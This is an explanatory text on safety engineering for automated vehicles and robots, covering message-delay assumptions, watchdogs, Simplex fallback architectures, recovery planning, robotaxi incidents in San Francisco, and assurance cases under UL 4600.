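Computer scientists developed the theory behind such watchdogs for computers that communicate over unreliable networks. *The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model* (Cristian and Fetzer, 1999) proposes a set of assumptions that lies between two older ones.

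| Model | Assumptions about messages and clocks | What a follower could do under these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Every message arrives within a known time, apart from failures so unlikely that designers may neglect them | Keep a fixed gap calculated from the delay bound |
| Time-free | Every message arrives eventually, but nobody knows when, and there are no clocks | Nothing safe at a short gap, because it cannot distinguish a slow message from a leader that has stopped sending |
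| Timed asynchronous | A message may be on time, late or lost, and any number may fail; each computer has a clock whose drift has a known limit | Recognise that its data is too old, and brake |

Cristian and Fetzer argue that the synchronous model is too optimistic for most networks. Designers can reserve capacity or add a second channel, but the remaining probability of failure may still be too high for a safety-critical system. The timed asynchronous model assumes less, so a real system is less likely to violate it.

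Designers who use this model still choose a time within which messages are likely to arrive, but the correctness of their protocols doesn't depend on that choice. If the time is too short, many messages count as late and the service often degrades; if it is too long, the system reacts slowly. The watchdog's limit involves the same trade-off, except that a slower reaction also requires a larger gap.

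A system in this model can't guarantee that its normal service will always be available. Cristian and Fetzer instead require it to be fail-aware, which means it must provide its normal guarantees as long as failures are rare enough, and every part that relies on a guarantee must be able to detect in time when the guarantee no longer holds. For the follower, "in time" means before the newest data is more than 150 ms old. *Fail-Awareness* (Fetzer and Cristian, 2003) applies the idea to systems that need to know when to switch to a fail-safe mode. One application was a fully automated train control system, where stopping is usually a safe response, though it may not be on a motorway.

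### Measuring age when the clocks disagree

The watchdog needs synchronised clocks to calculate a message's age. If the clocks may differ by 5 ms, the engineers can lower the limit to 145 ms or add 12.5 cm to the gap. Clocks also drift apart between corrections. In a test by Cristian and Fetzer, two calibrated workstation clocks drifted apart by less than a microsecond per second, so they would take more than a quarter of an hour to drift a millisecond apart. Clocks in cars may drift faster because they are exposed to larger changes in temperature.

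Without synchronised clocks, the follower can measure the time since the last message arrived. Messages that obey the delay bound can arrive up to 150 ms apart, so the engineers might set the watchdog to fire 150 ms after the last arrival. In the worst case, the last message before the braking takes 100 ms to arrive. The watchdog then waits 150 ms, and the brakes take 100 ms to act. The follower starts braking after 350 ms and needs 8.75 m.

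However, this calculation assumes that each message either arrives within 100 ms or never arrives, and a slowly growing queue violates this assumption. At the overloaded base station described earlier, the delay grows by 50 ms per second, or 2.5 ms per message. The messages therefore arrive 52.5 ms apart, which never triggers the watchdog. After ten seconds, each message is half a second old when it arrives. If the leader then brakes, the follower again needs a gap of 16.25 m, and with a gap of 8.75 m the cars collide at 3.9 m/s as before.

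*A Fail-Aware Datagram Service* (1999) presents a way to limit a message's age without synchronised clocks, based on the duration of a round trip. In the two-car example, it could work like this:

1. The follower sends the leader a numbered request and notes the time on its own clock.
2. The leader includes this number in its next message, along with how long it held the request before answering.
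3. The follower subtracts the holding time from the total time it waited.

If the follower waited 90 ms and the leader held the request for 20 ms, the two trips took 70 ms together. The leader's message therefore took at most 70 ms, though it may have taken only 40 ms. Overestimating the delay can cause false alarms, but it can't make old data seem fresh. If the message had taken 500 ms, the calculated maximum would be at least 500 ms, however slowly the queue had grown.

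### The cost of false alarms

With the watchdog and synchronised clocks, congestion no longer causes a collision, but it can make the follower brake needlessly. Suppose one message in 10,000 is late and nothing newer arrives in time to stop the watchdog from reacting. The leader sends 10,000 messages in 500 seconds, so this happens about every eight minutes. If fresh data arrives 50 ms after the watchdog's command and the brakes also take 100 ms to release, the follower loses only 0.3 m/s each time, though passengers would notice and the driver behind might too.

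Raising the limit to 200 ms would increase the gap by only 1.25 m. If failures were independent, two in a row would happen once in 100 million messages, or about once in 58 days of continuous driving. Cristian and Fetzer tested whether failures are independent by sending 3 million messages between eight workstations on a heavily loaded network. About 2.9% of the messages were lost, and one computer missed 53 in a row from another. If losses were independent, the probability of losing 53 given messages would be about 1 in 10⁸¹.

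Their results also show why engineers can't estimate the number of false alarms from a trial on a quiet network. When the load rose less than fourfold, from about 300 to 1,090 kilobytes a second, the share of lost messages rose more than a thousandfold, from 0.003% to 3.5%. These figures come from a 1990s office network and do not apply to car radios. But full buffers cause losses in modern networks too, and a buffer that is full for one message is likely to be full for the next.

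The leader takes 2.65 seconds to send 53 messages. To tolerate losing all of them, the follower would need an extra 66 m of gap. With the original limit of 150 ms, the follower would instead brake until fresh data arrived, slowing from 25 to about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) even if the leader never braked. A driver following closely behind might not react in time.

### The Cruise stoppage in San Francisco

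A watchdog detects that data is too old, but not why. As Cristian and Fetzer explain, a computer that doesn't receive an expected message in time can determine only that the sender or the message has failed. The follower can brake without identifying the cause, but engineers have to find it to prevent a recurrence. This can be difficult even after a public incident.

On the evening of 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise driverless taxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. State regulators had voted the day before to let the company expand its service. Cruise first blamed "wireless connectivity issues". According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023), the police confirmed that crowds at the Outside Lands music festival had overloaded the mobile network. The newspaper also reported that the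 poor connection had affected Cruise's ability to reroute the cars remotely. The festival was more than four miles away, as San Francisco (2023) noted in a motion asking the regulators to suspend their decision.

Within days Cruise gave a different explanation, which KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reported on 16 August. A pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians then came into contact with that car, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. Limited bandwidth slowed the advisers' guidance to several cars, and the cars took about 15 minutes to continue normally.

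KTVU presented this as a correction that cleared the network of blame, although the new explanation still included limited bandwidth. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's governing board, replied that whatever had disabled the cars, the remote assistants could not communicate with them in time to move them.

Cruise's second explanation involves two violated environment assumptions, that nobody obstructs the car and that remote guidance arrives promptly. The first violation started the stoppage and the second prolonged it. Cruise's first explanation mentioned only the network. The difference affects the choice of repair. Peskin told the Chronicle that Cruise was considering its own mobile network for the city, which might have made the guidance faster but would not have kept the pedestrian from obstructing the car.

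Some of the evidence favours the second explanation. Cruise said that its cars can drive without remote support and try to pull over if the network fails. If this is true, a poor connection alone should not have left ten cars standing in the road. But Cruise had an interest in showing that its cars did not depend on a mobile network, and the city, which was trying to stop the expansion, had an interest in showing that they did.

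The stoppage lasted about as long as Cruise's reported average, so its 15 minutes do not suggest an unusually slow network. According to the city's motion, Cruise had told the regulators that it took 14 minutes on average to resolve 177 incidents in which it had to retrieve a vehicle, but had not explained how it calculated the average.

A third possibility is that the advisers were overloaded. If ten cars request help at once, some have to wait even on a perfect network. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need to know when each car requested guidance, when an adviser answered and when the answer reached the car. They would also need the mobile operator's record of how busy the network was, because the cars' own data would show only that an answer was late, not why.

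The follower's engineers can prepare for such an investigation by numbering the messages and recording when each one was sent and received, and how busy the channel was. If delays grow steadily while the channel is busy, congestion is the likely cause. If message numbers are missing while the channel is quiet, the engineers should examine the leader's radio or check whether a lorry was blocking the signal.

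## Choosing what the system does when an assumption fails

Such an investigation can take weeks, but the follower has only a fraction of a second to react when its data gets too old. Engineers therefore choose in advance a fallback behaviour that the system switches to when an assumption fails or the system can no longer confirm it. The follower's fallback so far is to brake fully when the watchdog commands it. Several alternatives exist, each safe only under certain conditions.

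| Fallback | In the two-car example | What it needs in order to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a simpler, verified controller | A controller that can only brake takes over | The switch comes while this controller can still prevent a collision |
| Widen the margin | The follower slows down and lets the gap grow | Enough time to reach the wider margin |
| Restrict functions | The follower keeps short gaps only where the radio channel is quiet | A way to tell early enough that the car is leaving those conditions |
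| Ask a person | The follower's driver takes over | A limit on how long the person takes, and safe behaviour until then |
| Stop | The follower brakes to a standstill | A place where a stationary car is not a hazard |
| Plan a recovery | A program computes a new plan from weaker assumptions | A safe state in which the system can wait for the plan |

Asking the driver to take over can require a very large gap. If the driver needs two seconds to do so after the watchdog reacts, and the follower doesn't brake in the meantime, the follower needs a gap of 25 × (0.15 + 2 + 0.1) = 56.25 m.

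Widening the margin can work quickly because a slower follower needs less room. If messages take up to 500 ms, a follower matching the leader's 25 m/s needs a gap of 16.25 m, and driving 1 m/s slower than the leader takes ten seconds to gain the missing 10 m. But by the general formula for the safe distance, a follower at 22.8 m/s needs only about 6.1 m, even if it takes 650 ms to respond. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it reaches that speed in 1.1 s and can hold it while the gap grows. This helps when delays rise gradually, as in a growing queue. If they jump from 40 to 500 ms at once, the follower still has to brake fully.

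Stopping works as a fallback only if the system can reach a suitable place to stop. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the goal as a minimal risk condition, such as standing on the road shoulder. The vehicle has to reach it in finite time and stay safe on the way. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses "fail-safe" for a fallback that ends in a standstill. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, and a fail-operational system has enough spare equipment to continue at full performance.

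### The time left

Detection, switching and recovery together have to fit into the time left:

t_detect + t_switch + t_recover ≤ t_left

Here t_recover is the time until the fallback takes full effect, and t_left is the time until the fallback can no longer prevent the harm. In the two-car example, the watchdog needs up to 150 ms to detect old data, switching takes almost no time, and the brakes need 100 ms. A gap of 6.25 m leaves exactly 250 ms.

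This deadline comes long before the cars touch. After t seconds, the leader's braking has closed the gap by 3t² metres, so if the follower did nothing, the cars would not touch until 1.4 s. In the earlier collision caused by congestion, the follower began to brake when the cars were still almost 5 m apart, which was already too late to prevent the collision.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

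The Simplex architecture is a widely used design for switching to a simpler controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has these parts:

- an advanced controller, which performs well but has no safety guarantee;
- a safety controller, which is simple enough to verify;
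- a decision module, which watches the system and decides which controller is in charge.

The safety controller only has to keep the system safe, not do the advanced controller's job (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). For example, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a single predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

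The hard part is deciding when to switch controllers. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which violate no safety limit, from recoverable states, in which the safety controller can also prevent any later violation. Suppose a quantity x must not exceed 10 and grows by 20% per step unless a controller intervenes. The safety controller can reduce x by up to 1 per step, and the advanced controller can raise or lower it by up to 0.5.

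At x = 5, the growth is 1 per step, which the safety controller can only just cancel. Above 5, the growth is more than it can cancel. At x = 9, for instance, x is still within the limit of 10 but exceeds it two steps later whatever the safety controller does. The recoverable states therefore end at 5. The decision module has to switch even earlier, because the advanced controller may act once more before the next check. In the worst case, this takes x to 1.2x + 0.5, which is at most 5 only if x is at most 3.75.

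*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes a common error, which is confusing safe states with recoverable ones. It also requires the safety controller to have more power over the system than the controller it replaces, so that it can undo that controller's actions. In the example, if the safety controller could remove 2 per step, every state up to 10 would be recoverable.

For real vehicles, the set of recoverable states is difficult to calculate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between predicting the system's possible futures at run time, which takes computing time, and using a fixed set that engineers calculated in advance. Checking the fixed set takes little computation, but the set is usually smaller than the true one, so the system switches more often than necessary.

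Engineers can also use several fallbacks in sequence. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) backs up the advanced controller with two safety controllers that have different guarantees. Each has its own switching condition, with a margin that lets it start while it can still meet its guarantee. The follower could similarly slow down when messages take longer than usual and brake fully only when its data reaches the age limit.

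The decision module also has to decide when to switch back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it does so once the system is safe and stable. For the follower, one message arriving on time is not enough evidence to switch back, because congestion may continue. The follower's engineers could require ten seconds of fresh data before it returns to a short gap.

### A fallback must not depend on what has failed

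A fallback is useless if it relies on the assumption whose failure triggered it. If the follower responds to late messages by radioing the leader to leave more room, the request has to travel over the same congested channel. Full braking doesn't need the radio, but it doesn't solve the problem if the violated assumption is that both cars brake equally hard.

The same applies to the computer that runs the fallback. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the safety controller or decision module, the guarantee no longer holds. *S3A* describes a version of Simplex that puts the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip. The switching can also fail, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* says that research on safety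 algorithms tends to neglect this.

To check a fallback, engineers can list its assumptions and compare them with the assumptions whose failure triggers the fallback. They also have to look for a single event that breaks assumptions on both lists. For example, a follower that loses its radio link might estimate the gap from its own satellite position and the leader's last known speed. This estimate doesn't use the radio, but a tunnel can block both radio and satellite signals.

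### Planning a recovery after a violation

The fallbacks above keep a system safe, but most of them interrupt its task. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) presents software that lets a robot resume its task after a violation. A synthesis tool builds the controller for the task by combining the robot's skills, such as driving from one area to another by a certain route.

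Suppose a robot has to get from an assembly area to a loading area. Its only skill for this takes it through an aisle, and the specification assumes that an obstacle stays in a nearby walkway. While the robot is still in the assembly area, someone moves the obstacle into the aisle. The software responds as follows:

1. **Detect the violation.** After each step, a monitor looks at the situation before, the skill in use and the situation after. If these contradict an assumption, it interrupts the skill.
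2. **Relax the assumption.** The software adds the observed step as an exception. The obstacle now stays where it is, except that it may move from the walkway to the aisle in this situation.
3. **Try again from the current situation.** The synthesis tool looks for a new controller, starting with the goal that the robot was pursuing. Here it finds none, because the only route is blocked.
4. **Look for new skills.** A search program randomly changes the start and end points of existing skills until the task becomes possible, and removes any new skill the task doesn't need. It finds a route through the walkway. A motion planner then works out the actual movement. If it can't, the search continues.
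5. **Continue with a new controller and a new monitor.** If the search finds no suitable skill, the software stops and reports this to the user.

In an earlier method, the user supplied another assumption in such cases, for example that the obstacle will keep leaving the aisle, and the robot then waited for it to leave. Meng and Kress-Gazit instead give the robot a new ability, so it doesn't depend on the obstacle leaving.

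In a demonstration of the method, a one-armed mobile robot carried a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. Three violations occurred in a single run.

| Violation | Why the old controller could not continue | New skills | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone moved to the spot where the robot was going to put a block | The robot had nowhere else to put the block | Put the block where the stone had been | 16 s |
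| A full cup became empty while the robot was carrying it | The robot was not allowed to take an empty cup to the assembly area, and no skill started from its position | Drive back to the loading area in two stages | 10.7 s |
| A cone moved into the robot's path | Both known routes led through that spot | Three movements that avoid it | 95 s |

In each case, relaxing the assumption took at most half a second and synthesizing the new controller took at most 2.6 seconds. The random search took most of the time, and its results varied between runs. In another run of the second case, the search took 38 seconds but found a single movement that was enough.

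The robot can take this long because it can safely stand still. In 16 seconds, the follower would travel 400 m, so a vehicle on a motorway would need another fallback to bring it to a safe place before it could plan a recovery this way.

Meng and Kress-Gazit identify two kinds of violation that their method can't repair. If the robot's basic motion control is faulty, a new plan doesn't help because the robot may not be able to carry it out. If the violation has already broken a strict safety rule, as when an obstacle enters the aisle while the robot is there, no new skill can undo that.

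The relaxed assumption also allows the new step only in the exact situation where the monitor observed it, so a similar movement later can count as another violation and start the process again. In the demonstration, a motion-capture system supplied the positions of all objects, and a person entered the state of the cup on a keyboard. One run under these conditions shows that the method can work, but not how often it would succeed in an ordinary factory.

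### Blocking bad commands before they take effect

Like ModelPlex's controller monitor, some recent run-time assurance methods check each command before the vehicle executes it. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this approach in a driving simulator with a faulty planner that skipped required checkpoints, entered forbidden areas or wasted fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, because a car can miss a checkpoint without endangering anyone. With this monitor, 44% of trips succeeded, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its trip raised this to 73%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

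The benefit depended on how far ahead the monitor looked. A monitor that checked only the current state triggered the fallback about 30 times per trip, but the success rate stayed at 44% because the monitor often intervened too late. Looking one or two steps ahead raised the success rate to 52–54%, and looking four steps ahead raised it to 72%. Looking further ahead made almost no difference.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 trips that failed despite the monitor. The fallback activated in all of them but was not enough, and 21 involved dense traffic. The fallback only slowed the car and kept it in its lane, so they conclude that the remaining problem is mainly its limited ability to recover. However, detection came late or not at all in nine of these trips, so better monitoring would probably also help.

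*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that corrects individual commands instead of handing control to another controller. The program sits between a faulty cruise control and a simulated car that must stay more than 10 m behind the car ahead. In one test, the cruise control issued a command to accelerate after 1 second, when the gap was slightly under 100 m. The program delayed this command until 1.29 seconds, when the gap had reached 100 m. At 5.22 seconds the gap fell below 100 m again, and the program inserted a command to hold the speed. It suppressed another command to accelerate at 9 seconds and inserted a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds.

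The program took 4.67 ms per command on average, which is fast enough for this use. But the test assumes that the car ahead always drives at 50 km/h, and the program reads its surroundings only once a second. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, just over 10 m apart, and the car ahead starts to brake right after a reading, the following car covers 13.9 m before the next reading, so the cars collide if their brakes are equally strong. Sarwar and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical vehicle.

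### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In the following days, Waymo reported in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Sometimes, however, a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

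Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with the state regulator that its cars wait until staff answer such requests, "which usually happens promptly". Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable difficulties for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stayed at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back.

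At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes and more than 60 cars that people had to move by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stoppages among the 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic, so it doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an answer.

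The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Its summary of the hearing refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be a count of stops, since there were only 829 cars. The Voice of San Francisco reported that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. It also reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo would not disclose how many cars each assistant was responsible for.

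### The delay assumption behind a request for help

Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of requests. As in the two-car example, asking for help depended on a delay bound, here the assumption that staff would answer before a waiting car caused an obstruction. That assumption is likely to hold on an ordinary day, when requests from different cars are largely unrelated, but the outage gave many cars a reason to ask at the same time.

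Some invented figures show how this changes the waiting time. Suppose 200 cars share a staff that can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car asks once an hour, the staff receive about three requests a minute and can usually answer at once. Now suppose that during a blackout, each car needs help at another signal four minutes after its last request was answered. The staff can serve each car only once every ten minutes, so a car waits about six minutes each time, even though every car and employee is working as designed.

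A fallback must not depend on the assumption that failed. When one car meets one broken signal, asking staff for help satisfies this rule, because the broken signal doesn't slow the staff down. When hundreds of signals fail, the outage that triggers the fallback also disables it, because the staff get too many requests. Engineers therefore have to check the rule for the whole fleet, including the case where every car needs the fallback at once.

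A deadline would have limited the damage. If no answer came within, say, 20 seconds, the car could cross by the four-way-stop rule or look for a place to pull over. Either option would have to work without the staff, and would need its own safety argument because the car was unsure when it asked for help.

### Waymo's changes and the criticism

Waymo describes two changes in its filing. An alert now warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which in effect monitors the staff's workload. Waymo can also mark an area as without power, so cars there send fewer requests. At the hearing, Waymo's product director Chinmay Jain said that in a regionwide outage the cars would not need to contact remote staff at dark signals.

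Marking the area addresses the problem better than an alert alone because it removes much of the dependence on staff. But it assumes that Waymo marks the right area in time and that the cars receive the instruction, which they might not if a disaster also disabled the mobile network.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. According to Waymo's timeline, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Waymo's incident manager Sam Cooper said at the hearing that the company did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. Parking hundreds of cars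 also takes time, so the operator has to decide to suspend service well before its staff are overloaded.

"California loses power all the time," said another critic, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road-safety agency, in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Her remark weakens the case for treating a large blackout as too rare to plan for. Koopman proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

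In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith focuses on what the cars do while they wait. Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. Without one, a developer could call almost any standstill a safe state. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not should arguably not count as level 4, at which a vehicle handles its own fallback.

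Before Waymo explained the cause, Smith also speculated that wireless communication might have failed, or that the system for ranking and assigning requests might have worked poorly when there were too many. Waymo's account supports the idea of an overload but doesn't show whether the ranking made it worse. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival may not help in that case, because a blocked car can't move until staff have answered the one in front. Waymo has since set up a system to prioritise operational problems, according to SFCTA.

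Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch San Francisco's fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that, according to reports, manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). He asked for a working override and proof that the cars can handle large incidents. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

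Regulators can also restrict the operating domain. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways, which the company linked to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Such an order keeps cars away from a known danger while engineers work on it, but it can also make it harder for people to travel. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis off the streets during major events might be a short-term solution in some cases, but that hospital staff and night workers still need to get around.

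## Reviewing the argument and keeping it current

California allowed Waymo to drive on freeways and later ordered the company off them. Officials who make such decisions, and managers or customers who have to accept a system, need to know what its safety argument assumes and whether those assumptions still hold. Engineers record this in an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Many standards call it a safety case.

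An assurance case starts with a broad claim, such as "the follower does not hit the leader", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence supports each one. A formal proof can support one of these claims if its assumptions hold, so each assumption is a further claim that needs its own evidence. The need for this evidence is easy to forget because the proof checker has already reported success.

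### A record for each assumption

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act physically, ties every claim to a specific system configuration, set of tasks, environment and evidence. After a material change, engineers cannot presume that the old evidence is still valid. The record of an assumption therefore needs a scope, which states where the evidence applies, and a date or event at which it expires.

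The record should name the signal the monitor reads, the threshold, the response, the deadline for the response and the person with authority to act. The last two matter because, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, monitoring and human intervention offer limited protection if operators learn of a deviation too late or lack the information, time or authority to intervene. Waymo's delay in suspending service during the December 2025 blackout shows why the response needs a deadline.

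A complete entry for the delay bound could look like this. The trial results, software version and job title are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Every message arrives within 100 ms of being sent, measured from the leader's computer to the follower's, including any signature check |
| Claim it supports | With a gap of at least 6.25 m, the follower does not hit the leader |
| Role in the proof | Accounts for 100 of the 250 ms before the follower brakes |
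| Consistency | A model checker found a run in which all the assumptions hold, the leader brakes and both cars stop |
| Evidence | 3 million messages in 42 hours of dense traffic, all with a measured delay of at most 95 ms |
| Scope | Motorways without tunnels; radio channel busy at most 40% of the time; radio software 3.1 in both cars |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as either car's radio software changes |
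| Signal | Arrival time minus the leader's timestamp, with clocks that agree to within 5 ms |
| Threshold | Up to 95 ms, the assumption holds for this message; from 95 to 105 ms, unknown; above 105 ms, violated |
| Fallback | Full braking when the newest data has a measured age of more than 145 ms |
| Deadline | The follower sends the braking command immediately, and its brakes act 100 ms later |
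| Responsible | The manufacturer's head of radio safety, who reviews violations daily and can switch off short gaps in every car |

The evidence is weaker than the assumption that every message will arrive on time. The trial supports a rate of at most one late message in a million, and only if delays are independent, so the fallback has to handle any that arrive late.

Engineers who fill in the fallback should also notice that the second row is out of date. With the watchdog, a gap of 6.25 m is enough no matter how late the messages are. The safety claim now depends on the watchdog and the clocks instead of the delay bound, and both need their own entries. The delay bound now supports the claim that the follower rarely brakes without a reason.

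### The reviewer's questions

A reviewer doesn't need to repeat the derivation, because a proof checker does that more reliably. The questions below cover what the checker cannot verify. They are ordered to save work, since measuring delays on the road is pointless if the delay bound contradicts another assumption.

| | Question | Reject the argument if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What exactly does the theorem state, and about which version of the system? | The claim is broader than the theorem, or the software has changed since the proof |
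| 2 | What are the assumptions? | There is no list, or an item is so vague that nothing could refute it |
| 3 | Can they all hold in a run where the dangerous event happens? | The engineers can only show a run in which the leader never brakes |
| 4 | Does the proof depend on what the system does? | It still succeeds after someone deletes the code that commands braking |
| 5 | What evidence shows that each assumption holds throughout the operating domain? | The evidence is an overall average, or comes only from a quiet radio channel |
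| 6 | How would anyone find out that an assumption has failed? | Nobody could, or the monitor reports "no violation" when it cannot tell |
| 7 | What happens then, and is there enough time? | The fallback needs the radio link whose failure triggered it, or takes effect too late |
| 8 | What would make the engineers change or withdraw the claim, and who decides? | They cannot name any such result, or the person responsible cannot stop the cars |

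On public roads, the two-car example fails the fifth question. The follower may end up behind any car, and there is no evidence that every leader brakes at 6 m/s² or less. An operator that runs only one model of car on a private road could pass this question with brake tests if it also showed that the brakes stay equal as they wear.

For the sixth question, the reviewer should look at the monitor's code. In several systems, Zizyte and colleagues caused speed violations by sending negative or invalid numbers as the commanded speed, and they suspect that carelessly written comparisons were the cause. The watchdog could have the same fault. If it brakes when the age is greater than 145 ms, it would do nothing after receiving a corrupt timestamp, because computers represent an invalid result as "not a number", and "greater than 145" is false for this value. The watchdog should instead brake unless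 the age lies between −5 and 145 ms. The lower limit catches timestamps from the future, with 5 ms allowed for clock error.

The seventh question has no standard answer, because stopping is not safe for every machine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, which can be dangerous to stop immediately.

### What UL 4600 and American regulators ask for

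The safety standard UL 4600 makes monitoring part of the safety case. According to Zizyte and colleagues, it requires engineers to monitor in operation whether the system responds correctly to faults and whether the safety case's assumptions are still valid. It doesn't require them to combine this monitoring with fault injection, but Zizyte and colleagues recommend doing so because it adds substantial evidence with little extra effort. The follower's engineers could delay messages by 500 ms on a test track and check that the monitor reports a violation and the watchdog applies the brakes.

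"Safety performance indicators" is UL 4600's term for measurements that test a safety case in operation. Each indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold. A value beyond the threshold means a claim in the safety case may be false, even if no accident has occurred.

An indicator for the delay bound tracks changes across the fleet over hours or weeks, whereas the watchdog reacts to a single gap in the data within a fraction of a second. A thousand followers receive 72 million messages an hour. If one in a million is late, as the trial allows, the manufacturer should expect 72 late messages every hour. It doesn't need to revise the argument after each one, but 700 in an hour would mean that the evidence no longer matches conditions on the road.

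A private standard such as UL 4600 binds a manufacturer only where a law, regulator or contract adopts it. In California, a driverless taxi company also needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the permit covers a stated operating domain. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved an expansion of the company's domain on 21 November 2025, and Waymo then asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

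The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, oversees recalls. A manufacturer files a report that describes the defect, the risk, the sequence of events and the remedy. For a driverless car, the remedy may be a software update that the owner never notices. The report form has no field for the assumptions behind the design, so the manufacturer has to work out for itself which entries of its assurance case the defect affects.

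### Changing the argument after a violation

When an indicator passes its threshold, the engineers first need to find the cause, because it determines how the argument should change.

| What the records show | Change to the argument | Two-car example |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong in all conditions | Repair the model and prove the guarantee again | New radio software holds every message for 30 ms before sending it. The bound becomes 130 ms, the follower brakes within 280 ms, and the gap grows to 7 m |
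| The assumption fails occasionally, in a way that a weaker one would allow | Weaken the assumption and prove again | Single messages are late, but never two in a row. The gap grows to 7.5 m |
| The assumption fails only in conditions that the system can recognise | Narrow the operating domain | Messages are late only when the channel is busy more than 40% of the time. The follower uses short gaps only on quieter channels |
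| Nobody can explain the failures, or no useful guarantee is left | Withdraw the claim | Late messages follow no pattern. The manufacturer switches off short gaps in every car |

The manufacturer can narrow the domain or withdraw the claim within hours, but a new proof and new evidence may take weeks, so it should usually restrict the cars before looking for a better solution. Narrowing the domain also adds the assumption that the car recognises the domain's limits in time. If the channel fills up within a second, for example, the follower may still be driving at a short gap when the first message is late.

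Engineers might also raise the threshold from 100 to 120 ms to stop the alarms. This weakens the assumption, so it needs a new proof like any other change. The follower would brake within 270 ms and need a gap of 6.75 m. If the engineers change only the monitor, it will accept messages that the proof does not cover.

### Waymo's freeway pause of November 2026

Waymo tried to fix its cars' behaviour before California narrowed their operating domain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first incidents, in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving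 again.

The company then recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. According to the report, the software in the May incidents may have failed to recognise the zone, given priority to avoiding something else, or both. The distinction matters for testing because a car that recognises every cone may still drive between two of them to avoid a hazard.

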